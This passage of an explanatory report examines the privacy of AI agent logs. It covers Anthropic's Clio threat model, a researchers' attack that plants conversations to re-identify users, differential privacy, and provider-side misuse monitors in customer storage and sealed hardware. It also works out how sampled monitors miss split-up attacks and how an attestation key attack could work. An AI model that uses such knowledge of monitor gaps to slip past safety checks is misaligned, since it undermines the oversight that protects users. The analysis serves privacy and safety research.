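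- No inference: the data does not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

The law firm William Fry explains that data must meet all three criteria to pass. Data that fails one is not automatically personal, but the organisation has to investigate further.

Anthropic also uses the ICO's "motivated intruder" test, in which a hypothetical intruder is competent and will use any public resource to identify someone. Anthropic assumes that the intruder has the most capable AI models and knows how Anthropic Insights works.

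In its threat model, Anthropic considers conversations planted by an outsider but dismisses them as impractical. Anthropic publishes the sampling period only after a study, so the outsider would not know when to plant them or what the researchers were asking. The conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster and pass automated and human checks. Anthropic calls such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

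Random sampling may be the best protection. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, the target's conversation has a 99.9% chance of being left out, no matter how many conversations the attacker plants.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit and the threat model do not rule out their attack. They argue that by giving outside researchers access and publishing the results, Anthropic has given the researchers and their acquaintances an opportunity and a motive to plant conversations. These people could know a study's design in advance. The main remaining obstacle would be the number of conversations required, potentially millions. Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's September report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already operate on that scale.

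The researchers reported the attack privately to Anthropic before the audit became public. They say the company commented on the attack's feasibility, acknowledged the overall risk and was exploring better filtering and tighter access. They doubt these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

The audit is good evidence that a skilled team could not identify anyone from these clusters. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate manipulation, because the auditors worked from finished results and did not plant anything. The remaining risk is probably tiny for most users and greatest for people someone has reason to target.

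The EDPB's guidelines are compatible with both positions. They caution against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people, but allow an organisation to weigh the value of the information against the cost of obtaining it. They advise reassessing the risk periodically because re-identification tends to get easier, as AI agents have already shown.

### Differential privacy

Statistics can expose people even when no text is published. In an example from Anthropic's threat model, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. Anyone can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even if the report hides that figure.

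Comparing two reports can have the same effect. If 41 users ordered lamotrigine last month and 40 did this month, anyone who knows that the only change was Calder closing her account can infer that she ordered the drug last month.

Differential privacy prevents such exact deductions by adding randomness to published results. Let M be the procedure that produces a result, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

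Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Any result must be almost as likely without Calder's data as with it. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities have to be. If δ is zero, they can differ by a factor of at most 1.1 when ε = 0.1, 2.7 when ε = 1, and about 22,000 when ε = 10.

This limits how much anyone can learn from the result. Suppose Calder's manager thinks there is a 10% chance that Calder ordered the drug. Seeing a statistic with ε = 1 can raise that probability to at most 23%, while ε = 10 could allow it to reach 99.96%.

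The parameter δ (delta) allows a small probability that the limit fails. δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. A procedure that published each person's full record with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.00001. With 10 million users, it would expose about 100 of them.

The guarantee holds no matter what else an attacker knows. It also holds if the attacker has planted conversations, because the definition compares two datasets that both contain them. Planted conversations can distort the statistics, but they cannot make the result reveal more about Calder than the limit allows.

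Differential privacy does not hide general facts. If statistics showed that most people who order lamotrigine have epilepsy, a neighbour who saw Calder collect the drug could conclude that she has epilepsy, even if she had never used an agent.

### Protecting an event, a conversation or a user

The definition depends on what counts as one person's data. If a company protects each event separately, it hides whether Calder ordered medicine on a particular Tuesday, but her pattern of orders over a month may still be noticeable. Protecting each conversation hides everything in it. Protecting each user hides all of that person's activity and is the hardest of the three to achieve.

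A company that reports only ε can therefore mislead readers. If ε = 1 for each event, the guarantee for someone with 30 events is only ε = 30, which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about ten trillion.

A common way to protect a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which usually produces small numbers and occasionally large ones. The probability density of adding x is

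p(x) = e^(−|x|/b) / (2b), where b = Δ/ε

Here Δ (capital delta, unrelated to δ) is the most one user can change the count. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the noise, is √2 × b.

Suppose agents placed 40 pharmacy orders in a town last month, and the provider wants to publish that number with ε = 1 for each user.

| Most orders one user can add | b | Standard deviation | Published number, 95% of the time |
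|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 37 to 43 |
| 30 | 30 | 42 | −50 to 130 |

In the first row, removing Calder's order changes the true count from 40 to 39. Because b = 1, the probability density at any published value changes by a factor of at most e, which is the limit for ε = 1. In the second row, the noise must be large enough to hide the removal of 30 orders, so it obscures a count of 40.

The provider can avoid most of this noise by counting users who ordered medicine instead of counting orders. Each user then adds at most one to the count, however often they order. The noise also matters less for larger groups. A standard deviation of 42 is only about 0.1% of a count of 40,000.

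### A year of daily reports

Every new statistic about the same people reveals a little more. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for adding up privacy losses, two results with parameters (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂) together have parameters (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂).

Suppose the provider publishes the number of users who ordered medicine each day, with ε = 1 for each count. Over a year, these add up to ε = 365. The permitted factor, e³⁶⁵, has 159 digits, so the guarantee no longer gives any practical protection to someone who might appear in every report.

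Keeping the year's total at ε = 1 would limit each daily report to ε = 1/365. The noise in each report would then have a standard deviation of about 516, which would make a daily count of 40 useless.

A single annual report would work much better. With 40 users a day, the annual total would be 14,600. One user could add up to 365 to that total, so the standard deviation of the noise would again be about 516, but this is only 3.5% of the total. The provider therefore has to decide in advance which figures it needs.

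This rule assumes the worst case. Someone who could appear on only one day would still have ε = 1. More refined calculations also give lower totals when a company publishes many results that each have a small ε. Anthropic has no comparable running total for Anthropic Insights. It argues that combining studies would not help an attacker much, because each study uses its own random sample and time period.

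### Urania and a simplified Clio

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied differential privacy to summaries of chatbot use. The system starts as Clio does: a language model summarises each conversation, and the summary is converted into numbers. It then finds cluster centres with a differentially private algorithm, adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters that appear too small.

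To describe a cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the description. That model receives no conversations, so it cannot copy personal details from them. An instruction planted in a conversation could at most influence which keywords that conversation contributes.

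The fixed list could also reveal private information if Urania took unusual words from private conversations. The private versions of the list therefore include only words whose counts are high enough after noise is added. Another version takes its keywords from a public collection of chats.

The researchers compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of conversations, because Anthropic had not released Clio's code. The total ε in the table is the sum of the values they report for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

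| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics from the simplified Clio that Urania also found | How often a language model preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
| Low | 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| Medium | 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| High | 5 | 7.8% | 64% |

Stronger privacy made Urania miss most topics, with the number of clusters falling from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to about 300 at the strongest. A provider looking for unfamiliar uses of its product would therefore miss many of them.

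The preference for Urania's summaries doesn't show that they were good, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model graded their summaries separately. Urania's descriptions could also be vague or wrong. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania put the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", while the simplified Clio described it as "Russian Language Support and Communication".

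Liu and colleagues also tested privacy by trying to detect whether one sensitive conversation was among 100 synthetic ones. They measured success by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania, with ε = 21, and 0.58 for the simplified Clio. This was a weak test, since the attack did little better than guessing against either system.

Annamalai and colleagues tried their stronger attack on Urania. They deliberately made the test hard for Urania by using the list of possible illnesses as its keywords. When Urania used Claude models, the attacker was right 65% of the time with ε = 50 and 48% with ε = 25, compared with 100% against Clio. With Qwen models and ε = 50, the attacker was still always right.

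Those values of ε are so high that the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. The noise helped anyway because Urania sometimes named an unrelated illness, so the attacker could no longer trust the answer. A lower ε would provide a meaningful guarantee but would probably make the summaries less useful.

### Two million image conversations

Google has since used Urania on real users' data with a far smaller ε. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. The researchers divided the conversations into about 800 clusters and measured how often people asked for things like different lighting or a new background. For all the published statistics together, ε was at most 0.04 and δ was zero.

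With ε = 0.04, one conversation can change the probability of any result by only about 4%. Such a strict limit is possible partly because the study reports broad patterns in a very large dataset, where noise distorts the results less. The study also excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

Random sampling helps too. If each conversation has a probability q of being in the sample, an analysis with parameter ε has an effective parameter of

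ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

Sampling 1% of conversations, for example, lowers ε from 1 to about 0.017, but only if outsiders do not know which conversations are in the sample.

The study's privacy guarantee covers individual conversations rather than users. By basic composition, someone with 100 conversations in the data would be protected only at ε = 4, which means including their conversations could change the probability of a published result by a factor of about 55. That is still much stronger protection than the same person would get from the strongest setting in Liu and colleagues' tests. They describe protecting whole users as an open problem for Urania.

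Google has protected whole users in a different system. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system analyses data from people's devices inside secure hardware. Google's slides for a 2026 conference of USENIX, a computing association, give a user-level ε of 1 for discovering labels. They also list speed and memory as significant obstacles to using larger models.

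### Why investigators still need the log

Differential privacy protects what a company publishes, but the company still has to collect the data first. Adding noise to the statistics does not prevent a court from obtaining the stored log or a thief from stealing it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Urania does not address the risks of central data collection.

Differential privacy also cannot preserve the single record an investigator needs, because it is designed to make the result almost the same with or without that record. Suppose a differentially private alarm goes off 0.1% of the time when there is no attacker. With ε = 1 for each user and δ = 0, adding one attacker can raise that probability to at most 0.27%. Better software could not make this alarm reliable without weakening the privacy guarantee.

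Statistics can still help a company notice that many accounts are doing the same thing. Clio once found a cluster of conversations in which many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, found that they were working together and removed them.

For safety work, Anthropic had to turn off some of Clio's privacy protections. Its safety staff use Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the privacy audit, and they can trace results back to accounts. Only a few staff have this access. Tamkin and colleagues warn that even without these protections, Clio cannot reliably find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

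### Whether anyone has applied it to agent logs

No one appears to have used differential privacy to publish statistics about the logs of personal agents. Researchers studying agents have applied it to other kinds of data. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes private methods for retrieving documents and for generating synthetic data that an agent can search. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) examines how much an agent's messages reveal about the data it can access. The earlier work on exported logs that Xu and colleagues review mostly concerns redaction, pseudonyms and similar methods.

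Anthropic has already used its own system, without differential privacy, to analyze agents' work. METR's study covered about 250,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic had also run Clio on conversations in which Claude operated a computer, soon after introducing that ability in October 2024. The usual privacy thresholds did not apply because this was a safety analysis.

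Agent logs are hard to protect because each person produces so many records. Hiding all 6,000 of Calder's logged actions in a monthly count with ε = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 8,500.

The provider could reduce the noise by asking yes-or-no questions about each user, such as whether a booking had failed at least once that month. If it published how many users had a "yes" answer to each of 50 such questions, one user could change the counts by at most 50 in total. With ε = 1 for all the counts together, the noise in each would have a standard deviation of about 71. If 20,000 of a million users had a failed booking, the typical error in that count would be less than 0.4%. The counts would be accurate enough for the provider to find which parts of the agent need repair.

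A privacy guarantee for each user would not necessarily protect the other people in the log. A neurologist, for example, may appear in the calendars of hundreds of patients who use the same agent. Removing one patient's data would hardly change a count of the neurologist's appointments, so the provider could meet the guarantee and still publish a fairly accurate record of how busy the doctor was.

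## Monitoring without giving the provider the log

Some designs keep the log from the provider, or at least from its staff. The customer can keep the records in its own storage, the checks can run inside sealed hardware, or the whole agent can run on the user's device.

These designs rely on encryption, which scrambles text so that only someone with the right key can read it. A model can work only on readable text, so each request must still be unencrypted on some machine. The designs differ in which machine that is, who holds the keys to any stored copy, and what information leaves that machine.

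### Records in the customer's own storage

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which grew out of the dispute over the 30-day rule, both let a business keep the records in its own cloud account while the AI company's software searches them for misuse. According to The Stack, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas wrote the day after OpenAI's August preview that the two companies had arrived at the same solution.

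Suppose Ruth Calder's employer gave its staff an agent built on an OpenAI model. OpenAI describes the system in outline, and Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's technical guide, fills in the storage steps:

1. Calder's request reaches OpenAI's servers, where the model reads it as plain text and answers.
2. A classifier checks the exchange. If the classifier refers it for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response.
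3. The system writes the encrypted record to the employer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. The employer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.
4. Automated software examines related records together.
5. If it finds a risk, the employer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account.

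The text is therefore readable at least twice, once while the model answers and again while the monitor compares records. OpenAI's announcement does not specify whose machines run this comparison. If the employer turns on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a stored record. An employer that wants to appeal can send OpenAI the text.

Because the system stores only referred and sampled exchanges, it could miss an attack whose steps all look innocent. Suppose that an attacker sends five such requests, that the classifier refers none of them, and that the sampling rule keeps a random 10% of traffic. The chance that at least two of the five reach storage, where the monitor can compare them, is

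1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.08

A classifier that referred anything faintly related to hacking would catch much more, but it would also store more of the staff's ordinary work.

Anthropic's system seems to cover all traffic instead of a sample. According to Anthropic, automated software analyses a rolling window of activity for attempts to develop cyber or biological attack capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. Pogorelec explains that the customer's security team can fetch the case from its storage and feed it into its existing alert-tracking software. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy of the conversations once they have moved to the customer's storage.

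Customers have to opt in separately to storing the data themselves, managing the keys and fully automated review. A company that chose only the automated review would presumably still leave its records with Anthropic. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the checks and the data stays within its environment, so those customers have to trust Amazon or Google with the plain text.

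The two systems also differ in who learns of a problem. OpenAI receives a signal about each risk it identifies. Anthropic sends its flags directly to the customer, and its September announcement mentions no parallel signal to Anthropic. A customer whose credentials have been stolen will want that warning, but when the customer is the attacker, Anthropic has to rely on its other defences, such as checking each request as it arrives.

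*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published soon after the announcements, raises an objection that applies to both. Even if the company's employees can't see the data, its software can read it, because the software has to unlock the data to scan it. The provider can still learn whatever it programs that software to report.

An alert with 16 categories and four levels of severity could distinguish at most 64 cases, which is six bits of information. That is far too little to copy a letter to a lawyer, but a single category can still be revealing. If a government made a provider add a category for abortion pills or a planned protest, the monitor could perform a reverse search without anyone at the provider reading the logs. This misuse is possible but has not been documented.

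### What customers can use now

OpenAI began a phased rollout of Private Safety Processing to API customers on 22 September 2026, according to Convective. OpenAI's current terms list it as an option for customers approved for zero data retention and refer to a technical white paper. Customers have to set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

The terms also describe a variant called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", in which encrypted records stay on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. OpenAI can impose it on particular customers for particular models after written notice. No person may review the records "unless required by applicable law", an exception that could apply if a court demands them. In August OpenAI had promised that customers would control the keys to content it stored for them, but the passage on Private Retention mentions encryption without saying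 who controls the keys.

OpenAI's agents endpoint supports neither zero retention nor Private Retention. A developer can avoid this by running the agent's software elsewhere and sending each step to OpenAI's responses endpoint, which supports both. Even then, anything the agent sends to an outside tool falls under the tool operator's retention rules.

Pogorelec says the public beta of Anthropic's system is available on the company's developer platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's service to follow. The September plan also included Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, which are not on that list. Most employees would probably encounter an Anthropic agent through those two products.

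No independent audit of either system seems to be public. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible but thinks verifying it is the hard part. Customers can inspect their own storage, keys and access records, but these don't show what the provider's software does with the text while it is decrypted.

### Sealed hardware and remote attestation

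Sealed hardware addresses that gap. The provider runs the model or the monitor inside a protected computer that the provider's own administrators cannot look into. Before sending anything, the user's device requires proof of what software is running there, which is called remote attestation.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a well-documented example. Apple introduced it in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's own models. As Apple described it at launch, a request goes through these steps:

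1. Apple publishes each version of the server software and records its fingerprint in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the software, and changing even one character of the software would change it.
2. When a server starts, a security chip measures the software and signs the result, together with the server's public encryption key.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the public log. If either check fails, it refuses to use that server.
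4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. The machines that pass the request along cannot.
5. The server decrypts the request in its memory, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and discards the data.

The plain text exists on the phone and, briefly, inside the server. The server holds the decryption key, but Apple's staff have no general way to log in and extract it. Only the encrypted answer and a limited set of operating statistics should leave the server.

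Attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is safe. If the published version contained a flaw that leaked requests, every check would still succeed. Outsiders have to examine the software to find such a flaw, so Apple gave researchers tools to test it and published the source code of some important parts. Researchers have to repeat this work whenever Apple changes the code.

The proof also depends on the chip that signs it. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to extract the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary server look sealed. The attack did not involve Apple's chips, and it requires physical access to the machine. But the company running a data centre has that access,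 and the seal is supposed to keep that company out. In 2024, Apple sought to address this risk by inspecting and photographing components during manufacture and having an outside observer watch further checks.

Users also have to trust the software on their own devices. Apple writes the operating systems for both the phone and the server, so a phone update could in principle make the phone accept a server missing from the public log. Even a sealed server exposes the size and timing of its network traffic, which can reveal something about what an agent is doing.

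This design suits a single question better than an agent. Apple's servers don't retain requests, but an agent needs a record of its unfinished tasks, and a monitor needs past sessions to compare. The operator could store this data encrypted outside the server and release the key only to software with an approved fingerprint. Apple also routes requests through an outside relay to hide the user's internet address from its servers. A relay gives Calder little privacy, because her agent has to sign in to the pharmacy under her name.

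OpenAI is working on related ideas. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the company's Private Stack team, argues that attestation and similar tools can support strong safety checks without making human access routine. Tetali lists unsolved problems, including software updates, appeals and incidents. Appeals are difficult because someone has to explain why a sealed machine raised an alert. After an incident, investigators may need the records that the hardware was built to withhold.

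### An agent on the user's own device

A user can avoid the provider's servers by running the model on a phone or laptop. Calder's phone would read her calendar, choose a train and fill in the booking form. The plain text and the log would stay on the phone, which also holds the keys. The phone would send out only the booking, and the rail company would see the same details as if she had typed them.

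Size is the main obstacle. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. At 4 bits each, 4 billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes of memory, which a recent phone can manage, but 400 billion would take up 200 gigabytes. Small models may be good enough to reorder groceries but are more likely to fail at a long task across several websites.

A local agent also stops when the device is off. Some new products avoid this by giving each agent its own computer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) introduces always-on agents of this kind, which work across the apps a user connects.

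Many products could combine the two approaches by using a small model on the phone for private details and a larger one in the cloud for the difficult steps. Calder's phone could read all fourteen calendar events and send the cloud model only a request for a train that reaches Boston by 9:30 on Thursday. The cloud provider's log would contain that request but none of the calendar events.

Even when a log is described as "on your device", a cloud backup may copy it and a crash report may include part of it. The log can also be easy to read for anyone who has the device, including a controlling partner, a thief or a police officer whom the owner allows to search it. Someone who wants an agent's history to stay private still needs a strong passcode and a set date for deleting the log.

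The AI provider cannot detect misuse by an agent that reports nothing back, but other companies can detect some of it. For example, a bank can notice that one device is trying thousands of passwords, regardless of which model the agent uses. A local program can also stop an agent from sending a message to an unapproved recipient, although a user who controls the device could turn it off.

### Who can be compelled

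| Design | Can the provider read the log? | Can a court get it from the provider? | Can the provider find misuse across sessions? | Can outsiders verify the claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary storage by the provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the provider allows an audit |
| Customer's storage | Its staff cannot; its software can | Alerts and index entries; the text is uncertain | Yes, while the records last | In part: customers can check the storage but not the monitor |
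| Sealed hardware | Not unless someone breaks the seal or changes the software | Little, if the servers keep nothing | Only if the system keeps a protected memory | In part, through attestation and published software |
| User's device | No, if nothing is sent back | No; a court can turn to the user | No | Largely, by inspecting the software and its traffic |

When customers store the logs, most legal demands go to them instead of the AI company. This helps a large bank, whose own lawyers can examine each demand, but it may be worse for the people described in the logs. Many customers build agents for other people to use. A small travel company, for example, could hold the records of every traveller who used its booking agent and have nobody trained to contest a warrant or notify the traveller concerned.

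The AI company might still face legal demands for the logs. In the New York Times case, OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never had their data. With Private Safety Processing, however, a record exists that OpenAI's software can access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has said whether a lawsuit against it could extend to logs on a customer's servers.

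American civil procedure requires a party to produce evidence in its "possession, custody, or control". A litigant could argue that a provider controls records its software can unlock. The provider's best reply would be that it cannot decrypt them without the customer's key. That reply would be much weaker if the customer had left the key with the provider.

A government could also demand a change to the provider's software. It might order the provider to copy one user's requests as they arrive, before they are encrypted for storage. Keeping the logs with the customer or letting the customer hold the keys would not prevent this, because the model has to read the text first. In a system like Apple's, the altered server software would have a new fingerprint, and phones would reject it unless it appeared in the public log, where researchers could notice it. This is probably the greatest legal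 advantage of sealed hardware over a contract, although a second order to change the phone's software could remove it.

### What the employer gains

Under plain zero data retention, an employer had a copy of what its staff asked only if its own systems saved one. The new systems require the employer to hold records. Convective warns companies that they now have up to 30 days of encrypted AI interactions in their own storage, and that their access rules have to cover these records.

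Staff can lose privacy as a result. If Calder had used a workplace agent to write to her lawyer, a record of the message could have ended up in storage controlled by the employer she was complaining about. Anthropic presents its system partly as an extension of the monitoring that companies already do for insider risk (harm by their own staff). Its customers set the access policies. A cautious customer could let only a small security team open the records, and only after an alert, but Anthropic's announcement includes no such requirement.

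An alert is also a record, even if it doesn't include the prompt. An entry that links an employee to "offensive cyber, high severity" could affect a promotion or become evidence in a dismissal case. Most such entries could be wrong, because attackers are rare. At the 0.1% error rate used earlier, a company with 50,000 employees would get about 50 false alerts even if it employed no attackers.

The employee may need the original text to show that an alert was a mistake. If that text expires after 30 days and the alert does not, a false accusation could stay on file after the evidence disproving it is gone. Companies should therefore delete a dismissed alert along with its record, and preserve both if the employee disputes the alert. Gogia notes that OpenAI's system is not meant to be a forensic record and that, under zero retention, the customer has to investigate.

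### What ordinary users get

Neither of the 2026 systems covers a personal account like Calder's. The Next Web reports that Private Safety Processing does not change the data settings of ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to organisations.

Customer storage would be hard to extend to individuals. A business has a security team to investigate an alert about an employee, whereas a consumer service would send the alert to the suspect. A user could also delete the stored records unless the service blocked it. OpenAI's version could work somewhat better than Anthropic's because OpenAI receives the category and severity, but it would then have to decide, without reading what someone wrote, whether to ban them.

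A provider without the log would also find it harder to warn the police about a threat of violence. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for judging that number. Still, the police can do little with a report that contains only "violence, high severity", so a company needs some way to see the conversation behind a referral to make it useful.

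Sealed hardware seems the most promising option for consumers, because Apple already offers it to people who have no storage account or security team. A sealed monitor could compare a user's sessions and release text to a reviewer only when a second, stricter check confirmed an alert. In the earlier example of 10 million users, this would expose the conversations of 194 people, about 100 of them innocent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such a system for its consumer agents.
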